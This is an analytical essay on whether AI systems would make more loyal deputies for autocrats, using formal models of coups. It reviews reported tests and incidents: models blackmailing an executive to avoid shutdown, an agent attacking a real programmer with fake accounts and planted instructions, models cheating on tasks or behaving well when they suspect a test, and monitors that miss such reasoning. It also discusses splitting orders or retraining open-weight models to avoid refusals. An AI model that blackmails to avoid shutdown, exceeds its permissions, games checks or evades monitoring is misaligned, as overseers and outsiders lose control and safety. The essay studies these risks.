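In Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model, the vizier betrays the ruler for a bribe. An AI system has nothing to spend a bribe on, but the ruler cannot reward it with a wage for the same reason. He cannot frighten it either, because "you can't send an AI to the gulag," as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it.

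This makes even a slight conflict of aims dangerous. In the earlier example, the mediocre vizier's wage and his fear of punishment kept him from taking the bribe. A deputy who cares about neither wages nor punishment stays loyal only if he gains nothing from the enemy's victory, and even a benefit of 0.01 would turn him. A ruler can tolerate some greed in a man he can pay and punish, but he has no such remedy for misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that those directing it did not intend.

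An enemy could also bribe the engineers who maintain the system, or break into it. The people who built it might have made it secretly loyal to themselves, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss at length.

In Zakharov's model, able deputies are less loyal because the next ruler may hire them. Any new ruler would want to keep a good AI system, so it has excellent prospects if the current one falls, although it may not care whether anyone uses it. But a deputy who does not care about his future has no reason to protect the ruler. In the worked example, an AI system with nothing to lose would make no effort, and the ruler would have only an even chance of surviving each year. Its training would have to give it a motive to protect the ruler, which a human deputy gets from fear of losing his job.

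Paine's competent army stands aside in a crisis because it can serve the next government. An AI system might do the same without any motive if it obeys whoever controls the ministry's computers. Plotters who seized the building would then control the secret police. A ruler could avoid this by having the system obey him personally, but its instructions would have to cover what to do if he fell ill, died or was impersonated by someone imitating his voice.

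In Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model, the deputy wants to rule. Hardly anyone would accept an AI system as head of state, so its position resembles that of a court eunuch, who could not become emperor. However, some eunuchs still decided who became emperor.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler already hires the ablest general he can find and keeps him loyal by limiting his resources. A perfectly loyal machine would free the ruler from that limit, but the benefit may be small unless the machine is far more capable than an ordinary general. In their example with a threat of 1 and a general of competence 16, the ruler would be safer but would pay for more resources, so his net payoff would rise only from 0.55 to 0.56. With a competence of 100, it would rise from 0.67 to 0.81.

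### What copying and testing add

A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an organisation can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing power and retrain it quickly. This would give a ruler more freedom to dismiss a deputy he distrusts. When Xi Jinping removed his top generals, acting or unconfirmed officers had to fill many of the posts, whereas a ruler could switch off one AI system and start another the same day.

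Copies of the same AI system are less useful than independent advisers as a check on each other. Egorov and Sonin's council of two needs members who judge independently. If two independent advisers each miss one plot in ten, both will miss the same plot only one time in a hundred. Two copies using the same data could both miss it one time in ten. A fault that makes one copy disloyal would probably affect all of them, and if copies ran every police station in the country, they could all fail on the same day. A ruler could buy systems from different suppliers, but he would have to trust more suppliers.

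Testing is a clearer advantage. If an AI system stays loyal in 300 runs of the same simulated coup, the ruler can be 95% confident that it would betray him in fewer than 1% of such situations. This holds only if the tests resemble real situations and the system behaves the same way in both. The first condition is least likely to hold for the situation the ruler fears most, a real opportunity to remove him, because his engineers may not have thought to simulate anything like it.

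### How good the machine would have to be

Egorov and Sonin's 2011 model can be used to compare a human vizier with a machine that nobody can bribe. In the earlier example, A is 1, C is 0.8, Y is 2 and the enemy is strong with probability 0.7. A ruler who survives gets 2, minus 0.8 if he took countermeasures, and a ruler who falls gets nothing.

A perfect machine recommends countermeasures only against a strong enemy. The ruler's payoff is then 1.2 when the enemy is strong and 2 when the enemy is weak, an average of 1.44. With the best human vizier, his payoff is only 0.73 once a plot is under way.

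The machine can be much worse than perfect and still beat the human. If it never raises a false alarm, but warns of a strong enemy only with probability r, the ruler gets

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × r × 1.2 = 0.6 + 0.84r

This exceeds 0.73 once r passes about 0.15, so a machine that missed five out of six strong enemies would still be the better choice. False alarms make little difference. If the machine raises one against a weak enemy with probability f, the ruler's payoff falls by 0.24f.

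| Deputy | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|
| Machine that never warns | 0.60 |
| Best human vizier | 0.73 |
| Machine that warns on the toss of a coin | 0.90 |
| Machine that always warns | 1.20 |
| Machine with the human vizier's competence | 1.25 |
| Perfect machine | 1.44 |

Most of the machine's advantage comes from its loyalty. A machine with the same modest competence as the human vizier would raise the ruler's payoff by 0.52, because the ruler would no longer have to pay for loyalty or do without it. Perfect judgment would add another 0.19. Even a loyal machine that sounded the alarm constantly, whether or not there was a threat, would be worth more to this ruler than the best person he could hire.

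The later model gives a similar result. With the numbers used earlier, a lieutenant whom nobody could bribe would need a competence of only about 0.56, barely better than chance, to keep the ruler as safe as the best human lieutenant does. If that lieutenant's competence were 0.9, the ruler would fall 5% of the time, compared with 26% with a human lieutenant of the same ability.

A ruler should question these models before trusting a machine on the basis of their results. Deputies in the models can join or ignore an enemy's plot but never start one, so the worst a useless machine can do is fail to help.

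The machine is less attractive if it might remove the ruler on its own initiative. If outside plots occur in one year out of ten, and the ruler gets a payoff of 2 in a quiet year whichever deputy he has, then his average yearly payoff is 1.87 with the human vizier and 1.94 with the perfect machine. The machine loses this advantage if its chance of bringing the ruler down in any given year is above 3.7%. If plots occur only once in 50 years, that limit drops to 0.7%. A machine that looks much better than a human during a plot may therefore be the worse choice for a ruler who seldom faces one.

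A fair comparison also has to count the plots that human deputies start. If the vizier has a 2% chance of overthrowing the ruler each year, and outside plots again occur in one year out of ten, the machine is safer as long as its own annual chance is below about 5.6%. The ruler needs to know which of the two is more likely to betray him, but he can't learn this from the model.

### The ruler as a puppet

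In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argues that dictators should be terrified of AI. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Svolik's figures on modern dictators fit the same general pattern. Harari argues that a ruler who brings a powerful AI system into his government acquires a subordinate he has no chance of controlling.

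An AI system could control a dictatorship by manipulating its ruler, without replacing him, and Harari thinks that suspicious autocrats are easy to manipulate. A system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, Harari tells Spotmedia, it would have to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". Sejanus had a similar advantage while Tiberius was on Capri.

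Harari probably exaggerates how easy this would be. A ruler who distrusts everyone may distrust his computers as well, and Putin reportedly ignored experts who disagreed with him. A ruler who ignores his AI system gets no benefit from its ability. The more he relies on it, the more he gains from good advice, but the more easily it can mislead him.

The argument also seems to require an AI system that seeks power, but another of Harari's examples shows that a much simpler aim can cause harm. Facebook set its algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site. Through trial and error, the algorithms came to promote hatred and outrage, which did this best, and they spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar before the massacres of 2016 and 2017. According to Facebook's own research, 53% of all videos watched in Myanmar were played automatically.

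A ruler could make a similar mistake when he sets a target for his AI security system. If he rewards it for uncovering plots, it may learn to report plots that don't exist, and if he rewards it for pleasing him, it may learn to produce reassuring reports. Human security chiefs respond to the same incentives, but a chief who invents plots knows that he is lying and may confess under pressure. An AI system may have no such knowledge to reveal, because it may only have learned to produce the kinds of reports that scored well.

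Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* draws a related warning from *Nexus*, that a surveillance system strong enough to run a totalitarian state could sometimes act against the autocrat's interests. A system ordered to protect the regime might even conclude that the ruler was the regime's greatest weakness, much as the communists who removed Khrushchev did.

### Advice that the ruler cannot judge

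Suppose an AI system recommends that a ruler arrest his chief of staff tonight. If the ruler acts on the recommendation and the chief of staff is innocent, he loses a good general and frightens the others. If he waits for proof and the warning was right, he may be in prison by morning. If a human security chief had made the recommendation, the ruler could ask for the names of witnesses and have someone else question them. An AI system may have combined millions of small signals, none of which means much by itself, so there may be no witnesses to question.

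Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may become too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may depend on still more AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly expects military operations to become so opaque that real human oversight is impractical. A ruler can still record the system's forecasts and check how many come true. This works for frequent events such as protests, but it works badly for coups because they are rare and because an arrest that prevents one also destroys the evidence that it would have happened.

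The problem is older than AI. In Egorov and Sonin's first model, the ruler needs the vizier because the vizier knows more than he does. But a ruler can understand a human adviser's motives even when he cannot follow the adviser's reasoning. Marcos could not have planned a counter-insurgency campaign, but he knew what Ver would lose if Marcos fell. A ruler using an AI system would have to rely on engineers to tell him what it is likely to do.

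A ruler could keep human experts to check the AI system, but they would need to be competent enough to find its mistakes and loyal enough to report them, so he would face the same trade-off between loyalty and competence in choosing them. If he used AI because he could not trust people, he may have no such experts left. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that someone who seizes power with AI must trust the AI systems to do the job and cannot easily use humans to control them. The reader concludes that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves.

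A perfectly obedient deputy also carries out the ruler's mistaken orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow similar disobedience. A dictator would want to remove the freedom to disobey from his security forces, but an officer's hesitation might one day save his life. It is hard to see how engineers could build a system that refuses only the orders its ruler would later regret.

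### Work that still needs people

Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Until machines can make arrests, guard prisons and clear streets, people will have to do this work and someone will have to command them. AI may take over the intelligence work, but the ruler would still face a loyalty-competence trade-off in choosing that commander.

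The 2011 example can include this limit. A warning helps only if someone acts on it, so r should be the chance that the machine gives the warning multiplied by the chance that the troops obey the order that follows. If the machine detects 90% of strong enemies but the troops obey only half the time, r is 0.45 and the ruler gets 0.98. This is still more than 0.73, but far less than the 1.44 he would get with a perfect machine and perfectly obedient troops.

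An honest AI system might have told Bashir in January 2019 that Gosh was talking to jailed opposition leaders, and Bashir could then have dismissed him three months before the coup. In April it might have told Bashir that nobody was going to clear the protest camp, but that warning would have come too late to help much, because his commanders had already turned against him and he had no other force to send. Egorov and Sonin's later model includes a safe policy that never fails, but in Khartoum that policy would have depended on the men who were about to arrest Bashir.

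## Tests and incidents showing how far AI systems obey

Whether a machine would serve a ruler better than a human security chief depends largely on how often it would turn against him. In the earlier example, even a machine with perfect judgment was the worse choice if its yearly chance of bringing him down was above 3.7%. Nobody has measured that chance, but researchers have measured how often AI systems blackmail a manager, attack a stranger or cheat at their work, mostly in artificial tasks that last a few hours.

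### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put AI systems to work in a simulated company and tested how they behaved when they had a reason to act against it. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 read internal emails suggesting that it would be shut down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Such misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios, and was most likely when the model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

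These models acted as if they feared dismissal, as President Bazoum's guard commander in Niger apparently did. But the researchers had designed the situation to provoke this behavior, so the 96% figure does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary work.

Anthropic blames Claude's blackmail threats on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, a developer can train a known form of disloyalty out of an AI system, which no ruler can do with a general. However, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up describes misconduct that a ruler would be less likely to notice than blackmail, including altering records, hiding a change to a program and coaching a human to act on the model's behalf.

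### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI systems could hack by having them try to retrieve a piece of hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off some safeguards. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs (21%).

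In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through software maintained by a stranger. It submitted a malicious change to the project, created several fake accounts to press for the change's approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 described the programmer as a simulated character. If it had good reason to think so, its conduct was a mistake rather than disobedience. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by re-creating the situation without internet access. They stopped Mythos 5 as it was about to submit the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 statements indicating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model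 continue or asked it about the attack.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. A further section telling it not to attack reduced that to 3 runs out of 25. A ruler who questioned this system about its duties would have heard the right answers, as Bhutto did when Zia swore loyalty to him on the Quran.

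The model's arguments were also one-sided. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the programmer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified all supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. Their evidence for the motive is indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

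Mythos 5 went too far in trying to complete its task, much like Zia when he joined the fighting in Jordan without authority. No enemy had offered it anything, so this was not treason as the formal models describe it. Such behavior can still endanger a ruler. If he told an AI system to find the source of a leak, it might break into his generals' phones, and any general who found out would have a reason to move against the ruler.

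### Other unauthorised actions

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents from its own hacking tests. In each, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 computer systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

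The other models overstepped for different reasons. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it did not have permission. Clear orders would therefore help a ruler more with a system like Opus 4.7 than with one like Mythos 5.

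Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved only seven runs, but comparing seven with 481 million is misleading because only about 2% of the transcripts showed signs of internet access. Anthropic also didn't discover the earliest incident, from January, until August. A ruler whose engineers were equally slow would learn of a betrayal too late to act on it.

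Milder misconduct also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
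- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AI systems also cheat at the work itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, has published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another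 team was still using and filed no report.

The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal's article, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
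| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a system would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if the risk on each task were independent. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%. Real work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test does, but a security service handles far more than 100 tasks.

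Cheating makes an AI system look more competent than it is. Suppose a ruler tells it to check 500 informers' reports by morning, and it marks them all as checked without reading them. If one report describes a coup plot, the ruler misses the warning, just as he would if the system had sided with his enemies.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how a model may behave in more serious settings. That is plausible, but models may rank differently on different tests. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but never tried to attack an outsider in the AISI test described next.

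### Does disloyalty grow with ability?

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, repeating each challenge two to five times. In every challenge, earlier attempts had failed. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of models that did not.

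| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
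| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

The rate rose with ability across OpenAI's three models and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. One likely reason is that more capable systems can overcome more obstacles. A weak model that gives up because it cannot open an email account looks as well behaved as one that refuses to attack. Similarly, able deputies in Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model are more dangerous partly because they are more likely to succeed.

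Anthropic's later models reversed the trend. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Anthropic thinks better training is responsible, and found in a separate test that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models simply recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Models that suspect a test of their conduct generally do not attack.

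Other rates in the table are uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it may have treated the attack as harmless. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer ones.

How models behave also depends heavily on the situation. In Anthropic's own re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. A ruler who knew only AISI's figures would have greatly underestimated the risk from the same models in Anthropic's test.

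In another set of tests, AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. The newest models are not always the worst, so greater ability does not seem to lead automatically to disloyalty.

In the models of human appointees, the link between ability and disloyalty is firmer, because ability itself improves a person's prospects under the next ruler. An AI system's conduct depends more on its training, which a developer may be able to improve without making the system less able. The published results do not settle whether Anthropic has done this or has produced models that are better at recognising tests, a difference that matters a great deal to a ruler.

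### Orders to help a ruler keep power

An AI system that never exceeded its orders might still refuse some of them. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize extreme power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company reasons that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might.

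Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power by fair means, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly. An order to arrest opposition leaders before an election would probably fail this test even if the ruler had made it legal by decree. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

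Such a refusal protects the public, but the ruler would see it as disloyalty. Under the constitution, Claude should also object openly and should not deceive people, sabotage work or resist being shut down. A system that followed these rules would sometimes defect by refusing orders, but it would never attempt a coup.

An AI system would also be likely to defect when the ruler most needed it, like the competent army in Paine's model. Much of a security service's work, such as comparing phone records in a fraud case, looks like ordinary policing. Suppose the system obeys 999 of its first 1,000 orders, and the next is to help cancel an election. That record would give the ruler no evidence of whether the system will obey the order that decides his future. He might use an altered open-weight model to avoid such refusals, or break the order into parts that each look harmless.

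The public cannot fully rely on these rules either. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, though it acknowledged when asked that such attacks were harmful. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 joined in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. A system that condemned a coup in conversation might still help with one if it were given the work as a series of technical problems.

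Most tests of refusal have used less dramatic orders than keeping a dictator in office. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models the role of coding assistant in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks. In later tests, AISI found almost no such refusals by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. Because the tasks were lawful, the results are weak evidence of how AI systems would respond to a dictator's orders. They do suggest that obedience can change sharply between versions, so a ruler who upgraded his system would need to reassess whether it would obey him, as he would with a new deputy.

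### Checking loyalty in advance

AISI's tests of Opus 5.5 come close to the check a ruler would like to make. The model attempted no attack in 300 runs, which would normally suggest a true attack rate below 1%. But the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios, and the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such evaluations as "still nascent".

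Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, but a ruler's engineers could likewise overlook a situation in their own tests.

A ruler could also monitor the system at work. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents, and the new ones that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another monitor, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

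In March, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

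METR's main reason for reassurance was that these AI systems were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. This reasoning would worry a ruler who wants a brilliant deputy, because the more capable the system he buys, the less it applies.

Reading a model's internal activity might eventually be a better check than watching its conduct, an option no ruler has with a general. It would be especially useful if models can hide their aims, and IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports research suggesting that they can. In the Mythos 5 incident, such methods gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure of its claims than it appeared.

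In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that it was making better progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A ruler could use them to choose which warnings to investigate, but he would be unwise to give a system command of his guards because its internal activity looked harmless.

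### Years of service

Even a realistic test covers only a short period. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a security chief may serve for a decade. If an AI system held the post that long, the ruler's orders would change, engineers would update the system, and it would build up a long record of his secrets. A test of the original system would be poor evidence about the later one.

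The number of opportunities for betrayal also matters. Suppose a ruler wants to keep the yearly chance of a successful betrayal below 3.7%, and the system has 50 opportunities a year to bring him down. It would have to betray him in fewer than about 0.075% of them. To be 95% confident of this, his engineers would need about 4,000 realistic tests with no betrayals. With only five opportunities a year, they would need about 400. Computers could run either number of tests, but inventing that many realistic situations would be much harder.

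A ruler's enemies would also look for weaknesses in his AI system. Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to talk AI systems into breaking their rules. In one held in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times at 0.3% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A plotter can hardly approach a general 1,000 times, because the general may report the first attempt. But if the ruler used a publicly available model, the plotter could practise on it in private and approach the ruler's system only when he knew what worked.

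An AI system could serve a ruler for years without betraying him and still leave him unsure whether it would later. Similarly, Bashir could not tell from Salah Gosh's first spell as intelligence chief what Gosh would do in April 2019.

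## The people who build, supply and run a ruler's AI

Even an AI system that never disobeyed would need people to write its instructions, guard its computers, train the next version and supply the chips. A ruler who replaced his security chief with such a system would still have to decide how far to trust each of these people, and the most skilled would be the hardest to replace.

### Four posts that could betray a ruler

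| Post | What the holder knows | What betrayal could bring | How easily the ruler can find a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief engineer | What the system reports and how to change it | A bribe, or a job abroad or under the next ruler | With difficulty |
| Data-centre operator | How to cut the system off or let others in | A bribe | Fairly easily |
| Model supplier | The model's training and weak points | A better reputation, or favour with its own government | Easily if rival suppliers will sell to him |
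| Chip supplier | Roughly how much computing power the ruler has | Favour with its own government | With difficulty if few firms make good chips |

Of these people, the chief engineer is most like a security chief. He sees the system's warnings, perhaps before the ruler does, so he knows when a plot is likely to succeed. In Egorov and Sonin's models, well-informed deputies are easier to bribe. A more accurate system would keep the engineer better informed, so a smaller bribe would be enough to turn him against the ruler.

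The engineer who runs a ruler's AI also has a good outside option, since the next ruler would need someone to run the system and foreign companies might want to hire him. McMahon and Slantchev's remedy of cutting a deputy's resources would hardly work, because a plot would depend more on his access to the system than on his budget. He would also need fewer accomplices than Salah Gosh did, since he could hide a plot by setting the system to ignore a few phone numbers without telling anyone else.

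The ruler could instead appoint a mediocre engineer, who would be worse at planting secret instructions but also worse at finding those that someone else had planted. The ruler would face the loyalty-competence trade-off again, in a post whose work he probably understands less well than a general's.

A data-centre operator knows less about the threats to the ruler. Like Paine's competent army, he can do great harm by standing aside, for example by letting plotters into the building. A second data centre under another operator would protect the ruler if someone switched off the first, but it would give plotters another place to break in.

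A ruler can't imprison foreign suppliers. In the example from Egorov and Sonin's later model, the reward needed to make a lieutenant of competence 0.9 betray the ruler falls from about 1.6 to 1.1 when the punishment is removed. But a company that betrayed one government might lose its other customers. A chip supplier has less immediate power than other suppliers, because the chips it has already delivered keep working after it stops selling.

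The people who build, supply and run a ruler's AI endanger him less if they can only switch it off than if they can turn it against him. In the example based on the 2011 model, the best human vizier gave the ruler a payoff of 0.73 during a plot. An otherwise perfect machine would still give him 1.02 even if its supplier disabled it in half of all plots.

People who can turn the system against him are more dangerous. In the earlier comparison, a machine was safer than a vizier with a 2% yearly chance of overthrowing the ruler only if its own yearly chance was below about 5.6%. That 5.6% has to include the risk that someone uses the machine to overthrow him. If four people could each do so independently, each one's yearly chance would have to be below about 1.4%, even if the machine itself were perfectly loyal. At 2% each, the total would be 7.8%, and the ruler would be safer with the vizier.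 This somewhat overstates the machine's relative risk, because a human security chief also has subordinates who might plot.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Suppliers have already refused some security work. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

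Microsoft had known little about what its customer was doing. To respect customer privacy, it did not look at the stored data and relied on its own accounts, documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

The customer also seems to have been ready to leave. Extracts from the Guardian's reporting, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, identify it as Unit 8200. The unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A supplier's refusal is a weak threat if the customer has warning and another company will take the work.

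### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, had a more serious dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

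On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise exclude the company as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Exclusion suits a supplier the government can do without, but compulsion suits one it needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for the change.

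A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found no evidence that it could. Neither side disputed that once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. The company had no technical means of enforcing even its two remaining restrictions. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

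A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon in September in a separate case under a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent some national-security work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The court focused on future versions of Claude, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training and the Pentagon cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor who enforces restrictions openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

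The two courts' findings are compatible on the technical point, because a supplier may have no control over the model a ruler uses today but a great deal over the one he will want next year. The ruler could protect himself against the supplier by keeping the old model, but he would give up some ability.

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Yet parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best work. Officials kept discussing its new Mythos model with the company, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

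Suppliers may not know what their systems do in practice. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon was using a targeting platform that ran Claude. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports. He also said such use did not break the company's rules, because a human makes the final decision. A supplier with so little information could not easily time a betrayal as Gosh did, or notice that a ruler was using its model to hunt his opponents.

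Both disputes took place in democracies. Microsoft acted after a newspaper investigation, and Anthropic could refuse the government in public and then sue it. The owners of a company in a dictatorship might go to prison for refusing or suing the government, so their obedience would not show that they were loyal. Quarrels between dictators and their suppliers may stay secret, so it is hard to say how often they happen.

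### Running a model without its supplier

A ruler can avoid depending on a model supplier by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. His engineers can run it on his own computers and retrain it to obey orders it would otherwise refuse. The developer cannot stop them or take the model back.

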